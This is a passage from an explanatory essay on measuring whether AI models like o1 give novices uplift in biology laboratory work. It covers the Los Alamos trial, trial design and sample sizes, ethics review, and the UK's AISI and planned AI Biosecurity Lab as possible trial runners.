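Another way to save time is to study a few people closely. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each had up to two attempts to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, a routine task that took about three days.

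Three of the five people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had finished all the steps. Laboratory tests confirmed the protein for three of the four with the model and two of the three without it.

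These numbers are a poor measure of the size of the uplift. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to show a difference. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can finish. If a realistic task is too easy, researchers can make it harder by allowing less time or mislabelling some samples.

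That advice can lead to tasks that are too hard. The Active Site tasks, for example, were so hard that the trial could not measure the models' effect precisely. As a partial solution, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the work into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before, so that every participant provides information about every segment.

More radically, they suggest that researchers stop testing hypotheses. They argue that significance tests don't make sense here because people's ability and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. Researchers should instead record the mistakes people make and how they use the model, and give these observations as much weight as the success rates.

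In the team's early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button, and people found the voice and video distracting. Using o1 with text seemed to solve these problems, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. A set of biology questions would probably have missed these problems. The observations also suggest a possible safeguard, which is to have models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

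Watching ten people use a model is fast enough to repeat for an important new release, and it can explain why a test score and a trial result disagree. But calibration needs a measured uplift figure for each model, which observation doesn't provide. Observers may also blame the model for mistakes that people would have made anyway, so they still need a control group. A problem that affects one person in 50 usually won't appear in a group of five.

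Romero-Severson and colleagues think larger studies are better. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that the number of people given the model should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, which they say would suit a study looking for success in about 1% of cases. However, if each person independently has a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

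A trial can combine measurement with observation. Hong and colleagues compared success rates in the Active Site trial, and Rodriguez and colleagues later drew on its notebooks and transcripts to show where people had gone wrong. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a similar combination for future work. They consider trials too slow to run for every release, so they want one or more large ones, perhaps run by a group of organisations, to identify exactly where models help. Test designers could then turn those situations into automated tests with text, sound and video, but they would still need later trials to check those tests.

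### Who could run the trials?

Righetti thinks people who can organise a complicated study are especially scarce among the skilled staff a trial needs. Many of the jobs are also specific to this kind of trial, such as teaching novices to get the best from each new model and reading hundreds of pages of conversations to find bad advice. A permanent team would get better at this work instead of disbanding after each trial and losing much of what it had learned.

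Ethics review also delays trials, but skipping it would be a poor way to save time. The Los Alamos team had its study reviewed before enrolling anyone, and recommends formal review even where US rules don't require it, partly because review makes the research more legitimate. A standing protocol would reduce the delay because the tasks and safety rules would stay the same. Giving participants a new model with its safeguards off could still require another review, especially if the model was much more capable than the last one.

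Access before release may be harder to arrange. If participants are already signed up, the days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it may be enough for a one-day comparison, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial. The company would also have to let dozens of outsiders use an unreleased model, possibly without safeguards. Supervised rooms and monitored accounts would reduce the risk of leaks and misuse, but would make the trial less like ordinary use.

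A government body with secure facilities could do some of this, and the UK already has one with relevant experience, AISI. Transformer reports that, in AISI's studies, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI checked this ability in a real laboratory. It also said that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, which isn't evidence of uplift by itself because some novices succeed without one. The fivefold figure is for writing plans, so it doesn't contradict the small effect Active Site found on laboratory work.

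Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that AISI will receive another £120 million. The same funding package creates an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly as credits for their models. Hindustan Times says the lab aims to speed up medical research and prevent people from using AI to build biological weapons.

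The lab could be a good place to run a standing trial. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, it will be an independent non-profit that brings together AI and biology specialists, and both companies will give it trusted access to their models. If each trial cost as much as Active Site's, the government's £100 million would pay for more than 50. But the lab's first priorities are detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, and Eastern Eye reports that details of its remit are not yet available.

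If the lab took on trials, the companies' credits would be less useful than the lab's own staff and facilities, because model use is unlikely to be the main cost. Trusted access would help most if it began before release and let researchers keep using a fixed version afterwards. The lab would also need the right to publish results its backers didn't like, since two of them would be supplying the models being tested.
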